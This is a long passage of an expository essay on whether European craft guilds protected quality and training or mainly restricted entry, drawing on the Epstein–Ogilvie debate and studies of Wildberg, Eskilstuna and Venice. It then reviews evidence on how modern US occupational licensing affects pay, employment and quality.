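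These cases show that a large export trade was possible without guild inspection. They are weaker evidence that guilds held other regions back, since Yorkshire and Württemberg differed in many ways besides their guilds. Ogilvie also notes that most European worsted industries had guild quality controls, so the successful exceptions may have had other advantages.

The successful regions also inspected work, but merchants, towns or governments usually did it. The comparison is therefore evidence against leaving producers to inspect one another, not against inspection itself. Maintainers resemble the Yorkshire merchants when they review a stranger's code, but they are closer to the Wildberg sealers when they review code by fellow maintainers whom they would rather not offend.

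Epstein had conceded part of this ten years before the exchange, in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998). He wrote that town authorities or merchant associations could vouch for exports as effectively as guilds, as they did in late medieval Douai and Milan. He thought quality control was too weak a reason for guilds to have arisen and lasted so long, and proposed training as the reason instead.

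### Apprenticeship and transferable skill

Epstein's argument about training concerns transferable skills, which are useful to a small group of employers rather than to one or all of them. A master who taught such a skill bore the cost of his time, spoiled materials and the apprentice's keep. He recovered these costs later, when the trained apprentice worked for less than the market wage. Suppose teaching costs a master 20 Gulden over two years, and the apprentice's work is then worth 10 Gulden a year more than his keep. The master breaks even after four years. If a rival lures the apprentice away after two years with better wages, the master loses 20 Gulden and may decide not to teach anyone else.

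Apprentices ran a risk too, since a master could use them as cheap labour and dismiss them before they had learned the trade. According to Epstein, guilds dealt with both problems. They could penalise or boycott masters who broke the rules, and they found a new place for an apprentice whose master had died. He thought this was arguably the best system available without general schooling and efficient bureaucracies. In his account, apprenticeships lasted longer than the learning seemed to need because the extra years repaid masters for their training. Adam Smith had taken the extra length as a sign that the purpose of apprenticeships was to keep people out.

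Ogilvie replies that worsted weaving took very little teaching. In 1582 the woollen weavers' guild at Calw complained that peasants and men from other crafts, sometimes joined by women, were selling worsteds abroad after only a few weeks or months of learning. The guild had a motive to belittle the newcomers' training, but none to admit that foreigners were buying their cloth. An English observer in the eighteenth century thought that a boy of ordinary ability could learn to weave in six months. Epstein's theory can explain why an apprenticeship would last somewhat longer than the learning took, but it does not easily explain why Württemberg required three to six years, followed by at least two and a half more as a journeyman.

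Widows provide another test of whether weavers needed a guild apprenticeship. The Wildberg guild did not train women but allowed a master's widow to carry on his workshop, and widows made up 11 to 14 per cent of the practising weavers. Nearly a fifth of them had been married for six years or less, about the minimum time a man needed to complete both stages of training. They then ran the workshop for about ten years on average. By Ogilvie's account, Epstein answered that these women had still been trained, even if informally. This concedes much of her point, since she denies only that weaving required a guild apprenticeship.

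Her evidence that the widows' cloth was good is weaker than it looks. She notes that it passed both guild and merchant inspections, but elsewhere she describes the guild's inspectors as lax and the merchants as obliged to buy each weaver's quota whatever its quality. Her remaining evidence is that the cloth continued to sell in export markets, where customers had a choice.

Weaving worsted was also a fairly simple craft, and Epstein's theory may work better for harder ones, such as goldsmithing. Ogilvie reports that in the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new master goldsmiths in Paris had served a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' sons who had not been apprenticed, and a quarter entered through "privileges", which guilds sold. Among the ribbon-makers of Rouen, less than a tenth came through apprenticeship, over half were masters' sons and a third had privileges.

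Masters' sons are weak evidence against the guilds, because a boy who grew up in a goldsmith's house may have learned as much as any apprentice. Epstein points out that a father needed no formal contract to make his son work. The sale of privileges is harder to defend, because guilds had no reason to sell exemptions from their rules if the rules were meant to ensure that masters had been trained.

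The value of apprenticeship is separate from the value of guilds. In late seventeenth-century London, guilds failed to make apprentices finish their terms, yet apprenticeship thrived. *the trouble with guilds*, a blog post generally hostile to guilds, reports Patrick Wallis's explanation that training and payment were spread fairly evenly over the term, so an apprentice could leave early without costing the master much. In the example above, this would mean that the apprentice's work paid for most of each year's teaching in the same year. The master would then lose little if the apprentice left for a rival, and would not need a guild's protection.

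David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Joel Mokyr (2018) built a model of how craft knowledge spreads. In a clan, young people learn from their relatives. Guild apprenticeship lets them learn from masters outside the family, though guilds also restrict entry to the trade. An open market in apprenticeships gives them the widest choice of teachers, if someone enforces the contracts. In the model, guilds therefore spread knowledge better than clans but less well than open markets. On this view, Epstein could be right about places with weak courts, where the realistic alternative to a guild was the family, but wrong about England and the Netherlands, where the state could enforce private contracts.

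### Travelling journeymen and the ribbon loom

Epstein argued that guilds also spread new techniques, mostly without intending to. Many journeymen travelled from town to town for work and took what they had learned with them. The most technically advanced trades, including mining, shipbuilding and printing, also had the most mobile workers. He cited an estimate by Walter Endrei that labour productivity in high-quality woollen production under guild control rose by about 240 per cent between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth century. That is only about a third of one per cent a year, but it contradicts the idea that guilds stopped all progress. *Guilds, Innovation and the European Economy, 1400–1800*, edited by Epstein and Prak, similarly argues that industry before the Industrial Revolution was much more innovative than earlier studies had suggested.

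Guilds opposed some inventions, but Epstein warned that it is seldom clear from the records whether a guild was protecting its income or thought the invention was bad. In the late thirteenth century, many makers of fine cloth refused to use the fulling mill, a machine that pounds cloth to thicken it. The early mills damaged better fabrics, but historians long treated the refusal as a classic case of guild obstruction because they did not know this. Opposition faded once the mills improved. Other inventions failed. Florence's first recorded patent, from 1421, was for a cargo ship designed by the architect Filippo Brunelleschi, which never delivered a load to the city.

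Ogilvie asks why anyone would need to oppose a harmful invention, since the people who adopted it would go out of business. This argument works well when the adopter bears the loss, but it is less convincing when producers share a reputation. A weaver who damaged his cloth in a fulling mill might profit from the cheaper process while his neighbours lost customers. But reputation does not explain opposition to a machine that makes much the same product with less labour.

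The ribbon loom had several shuttles and could weave many ribbons at once, which made it up to eight times as productive as the ordinary hand loom. Danzig (now Gdańsk) suppressed it around 1579. An inventor patented it in Holland in 1604, and within about ten years it had reached London, where wholesalers and wealthier masters introduced it despite fierce opposition from small masters and journeymen. Epstein uses the case to illustrate that one guild was likely to adopt what another had refused, and that guild members often disagreed among themselves about new machines.

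Ogilvie adds that most European states blocked imports of the cheap ribbons that Dutch and Basel producers made on these looms. A local ban on a machine does little to protect weavers if their customers can buy from the next town, but with the state's help, a guild could keep out the product too. The loom spread anyway, but for years the bans kept ribbons more expensive than they needed to be.

*The trouble with guilds* identifies a difficulty in Epstein's defence of guilds. He held that guilds were too weak to block most inventions, but also that they rewarded inventors by keeping valuable techniques secret within the guild, which would have required them to be fairly strong. Similar doubts apply to quality and training. A guild that could not enforce its rules against outsiders probably did little to restrict competition, but it also could not have guaranteed good cloth or protected masters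 from having their apprentices poached.

Records understate both the innovation that took place under guilds and the innovation that guilds deterred. A petition against a loom has a date and a list of complaints, but a small improvement in a workshop usually left no trace. Craftsmen also kept their methods secret, and Epstein observes that most guild secrets appear in the records only after somebody had passed them on illicitly. The records also omit any machine that a journeyman never built because he expected the guild to forbid it.

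### Seventeen thousand observations

In their exchange, Epstein had called for more quantitative research on guilds, region by region. Ogilvie's book *The European Guilds* (2019) supplies much of it, using more than 17,000 observations of guild behaviour from 22 modern countries over eight centuries. Each observation records something a guild did or required at a particular place and time, such as a fee it charged or a group it excluded. Ogilvie concludes that guild certification served members' profits more than quality, that guild training had no positive relationship with economic results, and that areas without guilds also innovated, sometimes more than areas with them. These findings make it difficult to dismiss Wildberg as an exception.

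Reviewers largely accepted the conclusion. *A review essay on The European Guilds* agrees that the evidence suggests guilds mainly benefited their members at everyone else's expense. The main criticism concerns cause and effect, and comes from *the trouble with guilds*, which shares Ogilvie's view. Regions with strong guilds grew more slowly than England and the Low Countries, but a declining trade may turn to its guild for protection, as the post suggests happened in Holland after 1680. Simple comparisons would then make guilds look more harmful than they were. The post recommends comparing how growth in strong-guild and weak-guild regions changed over time.

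The collection, though large, also overrepresents disputes, because merchants who were happy with a sealed cloth did not go to court. A historian who relies on court cases and petitions will therefore see more of a guild's failures and quarrels than of its ordinary work. Charters are biased in the guilds' favor, since masters wrote them to impress the authorities. The most useful documents are those in which people admitted something against their own interest, like the Calw guild's complaint that untrained weavers were selling successfully abroad.

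Because documents about daily practice are so uneven, some historians have relied on how long guilds lasted as evidence. Epstein stressed that guilds prospered for more than 500 years and disappeared because governments abolished them, not because they had failed. Ogilvie answers that an institution can make an economy poorer and still survive for centuries if it greatly benefits powerful people, including the officials who protect it.

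A German weavers' guild, evidently Wildberg's, spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings each year on lobbying and outside conflicts. Divided among 150 to 250 masters, this comes to less than one day's earnings each. According to Ogilvie, Epstein took such low spending as a sign that the monopoly was worth little. She objects that he overcounted the masters and ignored the time and private money they spent, and that spending on lobbying does not measure what a monopoly is worth. The last objection matters most, because a master who gained only two days' earnings a year from the guild's privileges would have had good reason to keep paying for them, however much they cost his customers.

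## Who got into guilds, and what happened when guilds lost their powers

If a guild's privileges were worth defending, its masters had good reason to keep them for their sons and neighbours. Historians can check whether they did by using membership registers. Many guilds recorded where a new master came from or whether his father was a member, often because masters' sons paid a lower fee. Disputes are less over-represented in these registers than in petitions and court cases.

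### Sons, neighbours and strangers

*Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) assembles records of more than 100,000 masters from 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices from 21, mainly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The towns range from Bristol to Vienna and from Danzig to Madrid. Newcomers tend to compete rents away, so masters with large rents to protect would admit few people from outside their own circle. A high share of such outsiders among new masters would suggest that the barriers to entry were low.

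| Region | Children of masters among new masters | People from the town among new masters |
|---|---|---|
| England | rarely above 20% | 45% |
| France | 26% | no average |
| Low Countries | 27% | 58% |
| German-speaking Europe | 44% (36% without Wildberg) | 38% |
| All guilds | 21–30%, depending on the half-century | 44% |

Each guild counts once in these averages, whatever its size. German guilds look the most closed when judged by family, but more open than English or Dutch ones when judged by place of origin, probably because the two figures come from different sets of guilds, nine for family and 33 for origin. On average, 45 per cent of apprentices were local, almost the same share as among masters.

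Some guilds were much more closed than the average. Among Wildberg's worsted weavers, masters' sons rose from 60 per cent of new masters in 1598–1647 to 91 per cent after 1666. In the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch, every member of the butchers' guild in the second half of the eighteenth century was the son or son-in-law of a butcher in the guild, and some joined as toddlers. The town's meat hall had a fixed number of stalls, all privately owned. But masters' children were only 9 per cent of the town's new coopers and 12 per cent of its new goldsmiths.

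A town's size predicted its guilds' openness better than its region did. The regression reported by Prak and colleagues predicts that masters' children would make up about 52 per cent of new masters in a town of 2,000 people and 16 per cent in a city of 500,000. Large towns needed immigrants because so many inhabitants died young, and they also found it harder to police who was working. Because so many guilds were in small towns, most guilds may have been fairly closed even if most masters belonged to open ones. However, the two smallest towns in the data are both German, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of region.

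Political power is a more direct test of the rent account, since a guild with seats in the town government could write its own entry rules. Masters' children made up 39 per cent of new masters in towns where guilds held such power and 25 per cent elsewhere. Stigler's theory predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap is not statistically significant. Only five towns had politically powerful guilds, and if power made no difference, samples this small would still produce a gap at least as wide about one time in six. People from the town made up almost the same share of new masters in both groups, at 41 per cent where guilds held power and 39 per cent elsewhere. London's guilds had political power and still took in many migrants.

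Changes within one town are more informative. The guilds of Ghent strongly influenced the town's government until 1540 and again from 1579 to 1584. Between those periods and after 1584, the Habsburg rulers shut them out of government and made them admit more outsiders. Masters' sons took a much larger share of places when the guilds had this influence.

Sons often follow their fathers into a trade even without a guild, so a high share of sons in a guild does not prove that it kept others out. In industrial Lancashire, more than 60 per cent of textile workers had entered their father's trade, as had about half of new artisans in nineteenth-century London and Barcelona. The share of sons in a typical guild, about a quarter, looks low by comparison. Masters' places of origin also need to be compared with those of the wider population. In early seventeenth-century London, 23 per cent of new guild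 masters came from the city when guilds are weighted by size. The share among women in London, a rough guide to how many migrants lived there, was also 23 per cent. In Rotterdam, however, 77 per cent of goldsmiths were local, compared with only 45 per cent of the population.

### Open to strangers, closed to competition

These figures are strong evidence that guilds were not usually hereditary clubs, but much weaker evidence that guilds did not restrict competition, because a guild can admit outsiders and still limit its numbers. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the metal-engravers' guild allowed at most 20 masters. If five engravers died and immigrants replaced them, every new master would be an outsider, but customers would still have at most 20 engravers to choose from.

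Vienna's guilds were very open by origin: only 13 per cent of the city's master tailors and 15 per cent of its master shoemakers in 1742 were from Vienna. Yet Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, places Vienna among the cities where guild masters headed only 10 to 30 per cent of households, compared with an average of 36 per cent across 47 European towns. The guilds were not the only cause of this low figure, since a court city like Vienna had many officials and servants who would never have wanted to join one. But it does show that masters' birthplaces reveal little about how many places the guilds offered. Similarly, an open source project could have many first-time contributors among the people it accepts and still turn most newcomers away.

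Prak and colleagues left women out of their analysis because nearly all guilds excluded them, so there was little variation to measure. Ogilvie found that well under 1 per cent of guilds admitted women as masters. Widows could often continue a husband's workshop, as at Wildberg, but usually under conditions, and women outside masters' households could not legally do the work. A guild can therefore score as open on their measure while excluding women for reasons unrelated to skill.

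Men faced other barriers. Most guilds required town citizenship, which cost money and could be refused. Berne rejected more than 40 per cent of applications between 1584 and 1614, most often those of poorer people. Some guilds also required a sponsor or a vote of the members. In 1553 a journeyman named Wolfgang Vincentz put off his return to Breslau because he did not know which masters there might oppose him. Newcomers to a project that relies on vouching can face similar uncertainty.

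Fees are Ogilvie's best evidence of how high the barriers were. Across 1,102 guilds between 1233 and 1809, the average fee for mastership was 276 days' wages for a labourer, more than a year's earnings. In a sample of 245 guilds, masters' sons paid 43 per cent of what other local applicants did. Feasts, gifts and examinations cost extra. Some guilds charged far more. In the sixteenth century, according to Ogilvie's 2014 article, the Paris grocers charged a journeyman about nine years' wages.

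We can estimate roughly how much such fees could raise prices. If a guild admitted anyone who paid the average fee, a man who expected to work for 20 years as a master would join if it earned him at least 14 days' wages a year more than other work, ignoring interest. Newcomers would compete away any larger advantage. The master's extra earnings would then equal only about 5 per cent of a labourer's yearly income, and the fee would raise the price of the goods by less than that. For the Paris grocers, the same calculation gives extra earnings of nearly half a year's wages every year.

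The calculation supports Prak and colleagues' view that the burden on customers should have been modest, at least where guilds did not set strict quotas. But Ogilvie compiled the available comparisons of guild and non-guild prices and found guild prices 47 per cent above the competitive level. An average fee could not raise prices that much. Either the guilds in her comparisons also limited numbers or output, or the surviving prices come mostly from unusually strong guilds, whose customers had more reason to complain. Better goods could also explain some of the difference, unless the goods compared were of the same quality.

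Even an entry fee that barely raised prices could exclude skilled people who had no savings and could not borrow. But existing members profited from admitting strangers, who paid the full fee. This helps explain why a guild that wanted to protect its rents might still recruit widely.

The two sides are closer on the facts than their conclusions suggest. In Ogilvie's sample of 499 guilds, 37 per cent of members were masters' sons, which is higher than most of Prak and colleagues' averages but still a minority. They disagree mainly about whether a barrier that many men crossed did much economic harm. Membership counts cannot settle that because they leave out everyone who never applied.

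### When guilds lost their powers

Places where guilds lost control over entry provide better evidence of what guilds did, and Ogilvie's 2014 article gives several examples. In the 1750s, some Dutch town governments made guilds lower their entry barriers, and many poorer people, especially women, entered the trades. In the 1760s, the woollen weavers' guilds of Brno, in what is now the Czech Republic, lost their power to regulate entry and technology, and the industry immediately began to grow rapidly. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of women and men applied to practise trades that guilds had controlled.

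If guilds kept prices high, prices should have risen where guilds gained power. When the authorities in the German town of Coburg forced cartwrights and ploughsmiths to join guilds in 1618, carts and ploughs immediately became more expensive. But the Thirty Years' War began the same year, so the guilds may not have been the only cause.

None of these cases has a comparison group, so we cannot tell what would have happened if the rules had stayed the same. If output rises by 50 per cent in a reformed town and by 40 per cent in similar unreformed towns, for example, the reform accounts for at most 10 percentage points of the growth. Brno's woollen industry might have grown anyway, and a government may be more willing to remove restrictions when a trade already has good prospects. In France, the abolition coincided with a revolution that also changed taxes, property and the law.

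The rush of applicants may also overstate how many new workers entered the trades. Ogilvie stresses that guilds pushed many people into illegal work instead of stopping them from working, so some of those who applied for permission in France may have been seamstresses or wigmakers who had worked illegally for years. Legal status would have mattered a great deal to them, but granting it would not have added workers to their trades.

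Still, it is reasonable to conclude that entry rises when barriers fall, and modern data support this. Bredtmann, Otten and Rammert (2025), in *Entry Barriers and Business Dynamism*, found a large and lasting increase in new firms after Germany relaxed its licensing rules for crafts in 2004. It is harder to establish whether easier entry makes a whole town or region richer.

### The Free City of Eskilstuna

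In 1771 the Swedish state founded a "Free City" for metalworkers at Eskilstuna, where craftsmen could work without belonging to a guild. Guilds continued in other Swedish cities until 1846. *Guilds and Growth* (Berger and Jensen, 2023) used this difference to estimate the effect of abolishing guilds.

No other Swedish city was quite like Eskilstuna, so researchers compared it with a synthetic one, a weighted average of several cities that kept their guilds. In a simplified example, a town of 1,400 people abolishes its guilds, while town A, with 1,000 people, and town B, with 2,000, keep theirs. A mixture of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B also has 1,400 people. Twenty years later A has 1,100 people and B has 2,300, so the mixture has 1,580. If the reformed town has grown to 2,000, the estimated effect of the reform is the extra 420 people. In real studies, researchers choose the weights so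 that the mixture resembles the reformed town as closely as possible before the reform, usually over many years. If the two then diverge after the reform, the gap is unlikely to come from trends that already differed before it.

Berger and Jensen found that Eskilstuna's growth accelerated sharply compared with its synthetic counterpart, and that its economy changed structure faster. A century later, during Sweden's industrial take-off, it was among the country's most rapidly industrialising cities. They attribute this to mechanical skills that its workers had begun to build early. If they are right, this is also evidence against the view that craftsmen needed guilds to pass on skills.

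The study's main weakness is that the state changed more than the guild rules. According to Eskilstuna Municipality, small metalworking firms in the Free City also paid no tax or customs duties. That exemption could have attracted smiths from all over Sweden even if they had all had to join a guild. Comparing the city with a synthetic one cannot separate the two effects, because both changes began in the same place at the same time.

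The state also had reasons to choose Eskilstuna. Reinhold Rademacher had moved his forges there from Riga in the 1650s at the king's invitation, and eighteenth-century officials wanted a domestic metal industry that could export. A mixture of other towns can match Eskilstuna's past growth, but its suitability for ironworking and the government's interest in its success are harder to match. Some of the growth may also have come at other towns' expense. A smith who left a comparison town for the Free City would widen the gap by shrinking one town and enlarging the other, without adding to the number of smiths in Sweden.

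Guilds in the comparison cities were also losing some of their powers. *Sweden*, a historical and statistical handbook, reports that complaints about sharply rising guild prices led to an ordinance in 1762. Until then, guild members had elected the people who valued their goods. The ordinance gave that job to panels made up of one guild artisan, a magistrate, a merchant and a broker. If guilds elsewhere were becoming weaker, Eskilstuna's gain over the comparison cities understates the effect of full abolition.

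### Free entry and the size of the market

A comparison within Germany covers many more places. The Congress of Vienna divided the Kingdom of Westphalia, a state Napoleon had created, between Prussia and the Electorate of Hesse. Dohmen (2022), in *Freedom of enterprise and economic development in the German industrial take-off*, argues that the division of similar counties was close to random because it was part of a package deal. The Prussian counties had freedom of enterprise and no guilds, while the Hessian ones kept the guild system.

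Despite this, the two groups of counties developed similarly for years. Those with freedom of enterprise grew significantly faster only after the German customs union, the Zollverein, greatly enlarged the market. Freedom to open a workshop does little if there are too few customers to support another one. Prussia and Hesse differed in other ways, so some of the later gap may have had other causes, but the long period without a gap suggests that abolition may not be enough by itself.

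Dohmen's result also suggests that Eskilstuna's craftsmen may have gained more from the combination of free entry, exemption from customs duties and goods they could sell elsewhere than from any one of these. If so, Berger and Jensen's estimate could be right for Eskilstuna but too high for a Swedish town whose bakers and tailors sold only to local customers.

Studies of many cities give conflicting results. Ogilvie (2020) cites Stasavage's study of 85 European cities where some guilds revolted to gain seats on the town council. Cities where the revolts succeeded grew more slowly afterwards, while failed revolts had no effect on growth. Comparing successful and failed revolts is better than comparing cities with and without guilds, because the cities where revolts failed probably had much in common with those where they succeeded. Wahl's study of 282 German-speaking cities likewise found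 slower population growth where guilds had more seats.

Wabash College (2025) reports that Eric Wilhelm's dissertation is more favourable to guilds. It found that cities with craft guilds were larger than cities without them and that their growth rates were 7 to 9 per cent higher per century. The findings can all be true, because Wilhelm studied whether a city had guilds, while the other studies examined whether guilds helped to govern it. Craftsmen might benefit a town by organising and then harm it once they controlled the council. Growth may also have led to guilds rather than the reverse, since a growing town is more likely to have enough shoemakers to form one.

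### Venetian statutes and patents

Patents show what guild rules did to the work itself somewhat more directly than growth does, because they record attempts to introduce something new. Venice passed the first general patent law in 1474. The senate granted 43 patents by 1500, 126 in the next half-century and 471 in the half-century after that. A patent let its holder stop others from copying an invention, but it could also help the holder get around guild restrictions. Cosmo Scatini, a Florentine with a method of dyeing silk black, could join the dyers' guild of Venice because he held a patent.

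Guilds could oppose patent applications, and they had more reason to do so if their rules already protected them from competition. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2017), in *The Diffusion of New Institutions*, tested this with the statutes of 340 guilds in the Venetian Republic. Trades whose guilds strongly limited entry and price competition had fewer patents. Other statute provisions showed no such relationship, so longer statutes are a less likely explanation for the result.

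Trades with little to invent may also have adopted strict rules by chance. To account for this, Comino and colleagues used the fact that some guilds grew out of thirteenth-century religious brotherhoods. The brotherhoods had strict membership rules, which the later guilds often copied, but they had formed where a religious movement was popular, regardless of how technically advanced the local trades were. Strictness inherited this way was also associated with less patenting. The method works only if a guild's religious past affected patenting solely through its rules on entry and competition. That is open to doubt, since men who had worshipped together for generations may also have been better at uniting against an inventor.

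Fewer patents need not mean fewer inventions. Senate records include only successful applications, and one historian estimates that more than a thousand people applied for the several hundred patents granted. A strict guild might have discouraged its members from inventing or blocked outsiders' inventions, both of which would hurt customers. Its members might also have kept their improvements secret, which might not. Patents do not measure quality either, since a device could be new to Venice and make worse silk.

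### Cheaper meat, or worse meat

The butchers of 's-Hertogenbosch lost their monopoly in 1770, after the commander of the local garrison complained that they overcharged his soldiers. The town let in outside suppliers, and several new butchers settled there, eight of them Jewish. Three years later the guild protested that the newcomers charged less only because their meat was poor. The authorities restored the guild's privileges on condition that its members kept their prices down.

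Epstein and Ogilvie disagree on this same question in the case of guild inspection, and registers and growth figures cannot settle it. The new butchers would appear in a register as a success for open entry whether their meat was good or rotten. The guild had an obvious motive to criticise the meat, and the soldiers had a motive to prefer a lower price. The condition on prices suggests that the town took the soldiers' complaint seriously, but it does not suggest that the town disbelieved the guild's complaint.

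The other evidence on quality after guilds lost control is similar remarks. In 1828 the Swiss canton of Freyburg reported that prices had fallen and products had noticeably improved in the 38 years since it abolished guilds. But the canton was praising its own policy, and techniques improved in many places over those decades. *The Eskilstuna Industry*, an account of the town's metal trade, notes that its ironware "gained a good reputation" and sold abroad. The foreign sales are stronger evidence than the praise, because those customers could have bought their knives and locks elsewhere. The sales show that the goods were worth the price, as Yorkshire's "cheap and nasty" cloth was, but not that they were better than a guild smith's.

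## What changes in licensing law did to quality, prices and pay

In the quarrel over the butchers' meat in 's-Hertogenbosch, there was only one side's word against the other's. Economists who study occupational licences in the United States often have better evidence, because states make most of the licensing laws. The same job may need a licence in one state but not in the next, so researchers can compare pay, prices and sometimes the quality of the work.

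The economist Janna Johnson reviews the research on occupational licensing in the Journal of Economic Perspectives (2026). About 30 million Americans, over a fifth of the workforce, need a licence to do their job, compared with 5 per cent in 1950. More than 800 occupations require one in at least one state. Johnson concludes that licensing raises pay, that its effect on the number of jobs is uncertain, and that nearly all studies find little or no effect on quality as they measured it.

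Johnson cautions that most of these studies cover occupations that only some states license, which tend to be those where the case for a licence is weak. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so comparing states today cannot show how patients and clients would fare without those licences. Opponents of licensing sometimes omit this caution. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, links to Johnson's review when he writes that existing evidence does not support the claim that licences keep out poor providers, but he does not mention this limitation.

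### Comparing states with different rules

Licensed workers earn about 30 per cent more than unlicensed ones on average, but they are also older and better educated, so the licence may not be the reason. Kleiner and Soltas therefore compared states instead of individuals. Dispensing opticians, who fit glasses to a prescription, need a licence in 21 of the 50 states.

Suppose opticians earn $23 an hour in Texas, which licenses them, and $20 in Louisiana, which does not, a gap of 15 per cent. If people in other jobs also earn 5 per cent more in Texas, the state's generally higher pay explains part of the gap, and slightly less than 10 per cent remains for the licence to explain. Kleiner and Soltas made this kind of comparison with actual wages, across all the states and about 450 occupations at once. They used a government survey of 624,723 workers between 2015 and 2018, and left out occupations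 that every state licenses.

The method assumes that nothing else makes opticians in Texas unusual. If Texas had too few opticians for some other reason, their pay would be high with or without a licence. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that they do not fully understand why states license different occupations. They also relied on workers to report their own licences, and only 66 per cent of people with the job title "licensed practical" or "licensed vocational" nurse said they had one. They think such errors make their estimates modestly too large.

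### Pay, jobs and who bears the cost

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing an occupation raises hourly pay by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but reduces the number of people in the occupation by 29 per cent. Licensing adds about 0.4 years of schooling and delays the start of work by about 1.1 years. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from training that surveys do not count as schooling, such as the 1,500 hours of instruction or apprenticeship that most states require of cosmetologists.

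Whether the result is worthwhile depends on how much customers value the extra training. No survey records the quality of an optician's work, so Kleiner and Soltas infer its value from what people do. In their model, customers spend less in total on an occupation if its price rises by more than the value they see in the work. Taken at face value, the estimates for hourly pay, hours per worker and number of workers imply that total pay falls to 1.15 × 1.03 × 0.71 = 0.84 of its previous level. Customers therefore spend about 16 per cent less, which in the model means they are somewhat worse off. The number of workers falls by more than a quarter, which suggests that higher pay does not fully make up for the training, since people would otherwise be as willing to enter the occupation as before.

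On this reasoning, licensing destroys about 12 per cent of the value that workers and customers together gain from an occupation. Customers value the licensed work more, which offsets 80 per cent of the price increase. If the price rises by 15 per cent, for example, they find the work worth about 12 per cent more and lose the remaining 3 per cent. Workers bear about 70 per cent of the total loss, because higher pay makes up for only about 60 per cent of what the training costs them. This loss falls on the workers who have to train, since new laws usually exempt people already in the occupation, who get the higher pay without that cost.

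The estimate of 12 per cent is much less certain than the finding that licensing raises pay. Johnson cites an unpublished study by the economist Nicholas Carollo, who followed occupations as states introduced their first licensing laws. After 25 years, pay was 4 per cent higher than in states that licensed the occupation later or not at all, and employment had risen modestly instead of falling. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, the change in employment alone determines whether workers gain or lose, so Carollo's result would turn the workers' loss into a gain. Carollo also had the advantage of comparing occupations before and after a law, while Kleiner and Soltas observed states during only four years. But licensing can increase employment only if customers value the work enough to pay for the training, which may be true of only some occupations.

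Kleiner and Soltas found signs of this variation. Licensing seems to raise what customers will pay by more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern continued to the extremes, a licence would add nothing to the value of work that no state licenses and 50 per cent to the value of work that every state licenses, enough for licensing to do more good than harm. The 50 per cent figure is an extrapolation beyond the occupations they studied, but it is a good reason not to apply their 12 per cent loss to doctors.

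*How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, from the Mercatus Center, which favours less licensing, reports that a 10 per cent rise in the number of regulatory restrictions on an occupation raises hourly pay by 3.3 per cent. It also reports that restrictions have nearly tripled since 2019. If the relationship held for an increase that large, pay would have risen by roughly 40 per cent, which is hard to believe. Many of the new restrictions probably have little effect on who can do the work.

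Changes that loosen the rules give more direct evidence. During the 2010s, many states cut the training required of cosmetologists, from an average of 1,800 hours to 1,500. Johnson reports that more students then enrolled in cosmetology schools and completed their courses than in states that kept their rules. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983, while every other state continued. The Institute for Justice's *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* cites research on the change, which found that licensing had raised funeral directors' pay by 11 to 12 per cent and prices by 15 per cent. Licensed directors appear to have steered families away from cremation, probably to pay for the embalming rooms that licensing laws often require. These estimates come from a single state, so other changes in Colorado's funeral trade could distort them.

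### Midwives and estate agents

In the early twentieth century, many American women gave birth at home with a midwife who had little formal training. Between 1900 and 1940, many states and some cities began to require midwives to train and pass an examination. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effect of these laws from differences in their timing and details.

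By one study's estimate, licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. In a place where 70 mothers died in every 10,000 births, that would save about five. Infant deaths may have fallen a little too, but *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study, mentions this possible fall only for nonwhite infants.

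This is the best evidence that a licence improved quality. Death is a clear outcome, and the laws took effect at different times in different places, so one unrelated event is unlikely to explain the result. States might have introduced other health measures along with the licence, but the timing of those measures would have to closely match that of the midwife laws to produce the same pattern.

Recent midwife licensing has had different effects from the earlier laws, which restricted who could practise. The economist Jessica Kiser studied births between 1989 and 2021 in states that began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births increased by 20 to 30 per cent, and she found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or infants. The new licences gave mothers more choice of midwife. Licensing can therefore widen access to work if the previous rules were stricter.

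Some of the other positive findings concern estate agents. Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists studies of licensing and quality, with each one's quality measure and the direction of its result. Johnson and Loucks (1986) and Shilling and Sirmans (1988) used consumer complaints as their measure and found a benefit from licensing. Guntermann and Smith (1988) also used complaints but found no effect. Powell and Vorotnikov (2012) studied a requirement for agents to keep taking courses after qualifying, and also found no effect.

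A fall in complaints is weaker evidence than a fall in deaths. A stricter state may have fewer agents and fewer complaints only because the agents handle fewer sales. But a state that takes licensing seriously may make it easier to complain, which would hide an improvement. Still, most people sell houses too rarely to learn which agents to trust, so screening agents plausibly helps them.

The Institute for Justice is a law firm that campaigns against licensing, so it had no motive to exaggerate the number of positive findings. Its list breaks down as follows.

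| Occupation | Quality better | Mixed | No effect | Quality worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Estate agents and brokers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Accountants | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dentists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Midwives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse practitioners | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Of the 29 entries, only five are clearly positive and only 12 report no effect, so even on the evidence of a list compiled by opponents of licensing, it is too simple to say that licensing has no effect on quality. Counting studies is also crude, because it gives a careful study of thousands of deaths the same weight as a small study of florists.

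### Dentists, teachers and nurse practitioners

Every state licenses dentists, but some make the licence harder to obtain. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser rules. Stricter licensing raised the price of some dental services but did not improve dental health. *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?* (Smith, Freeman and Caldwell, 2018) also reports the finding on dental health.

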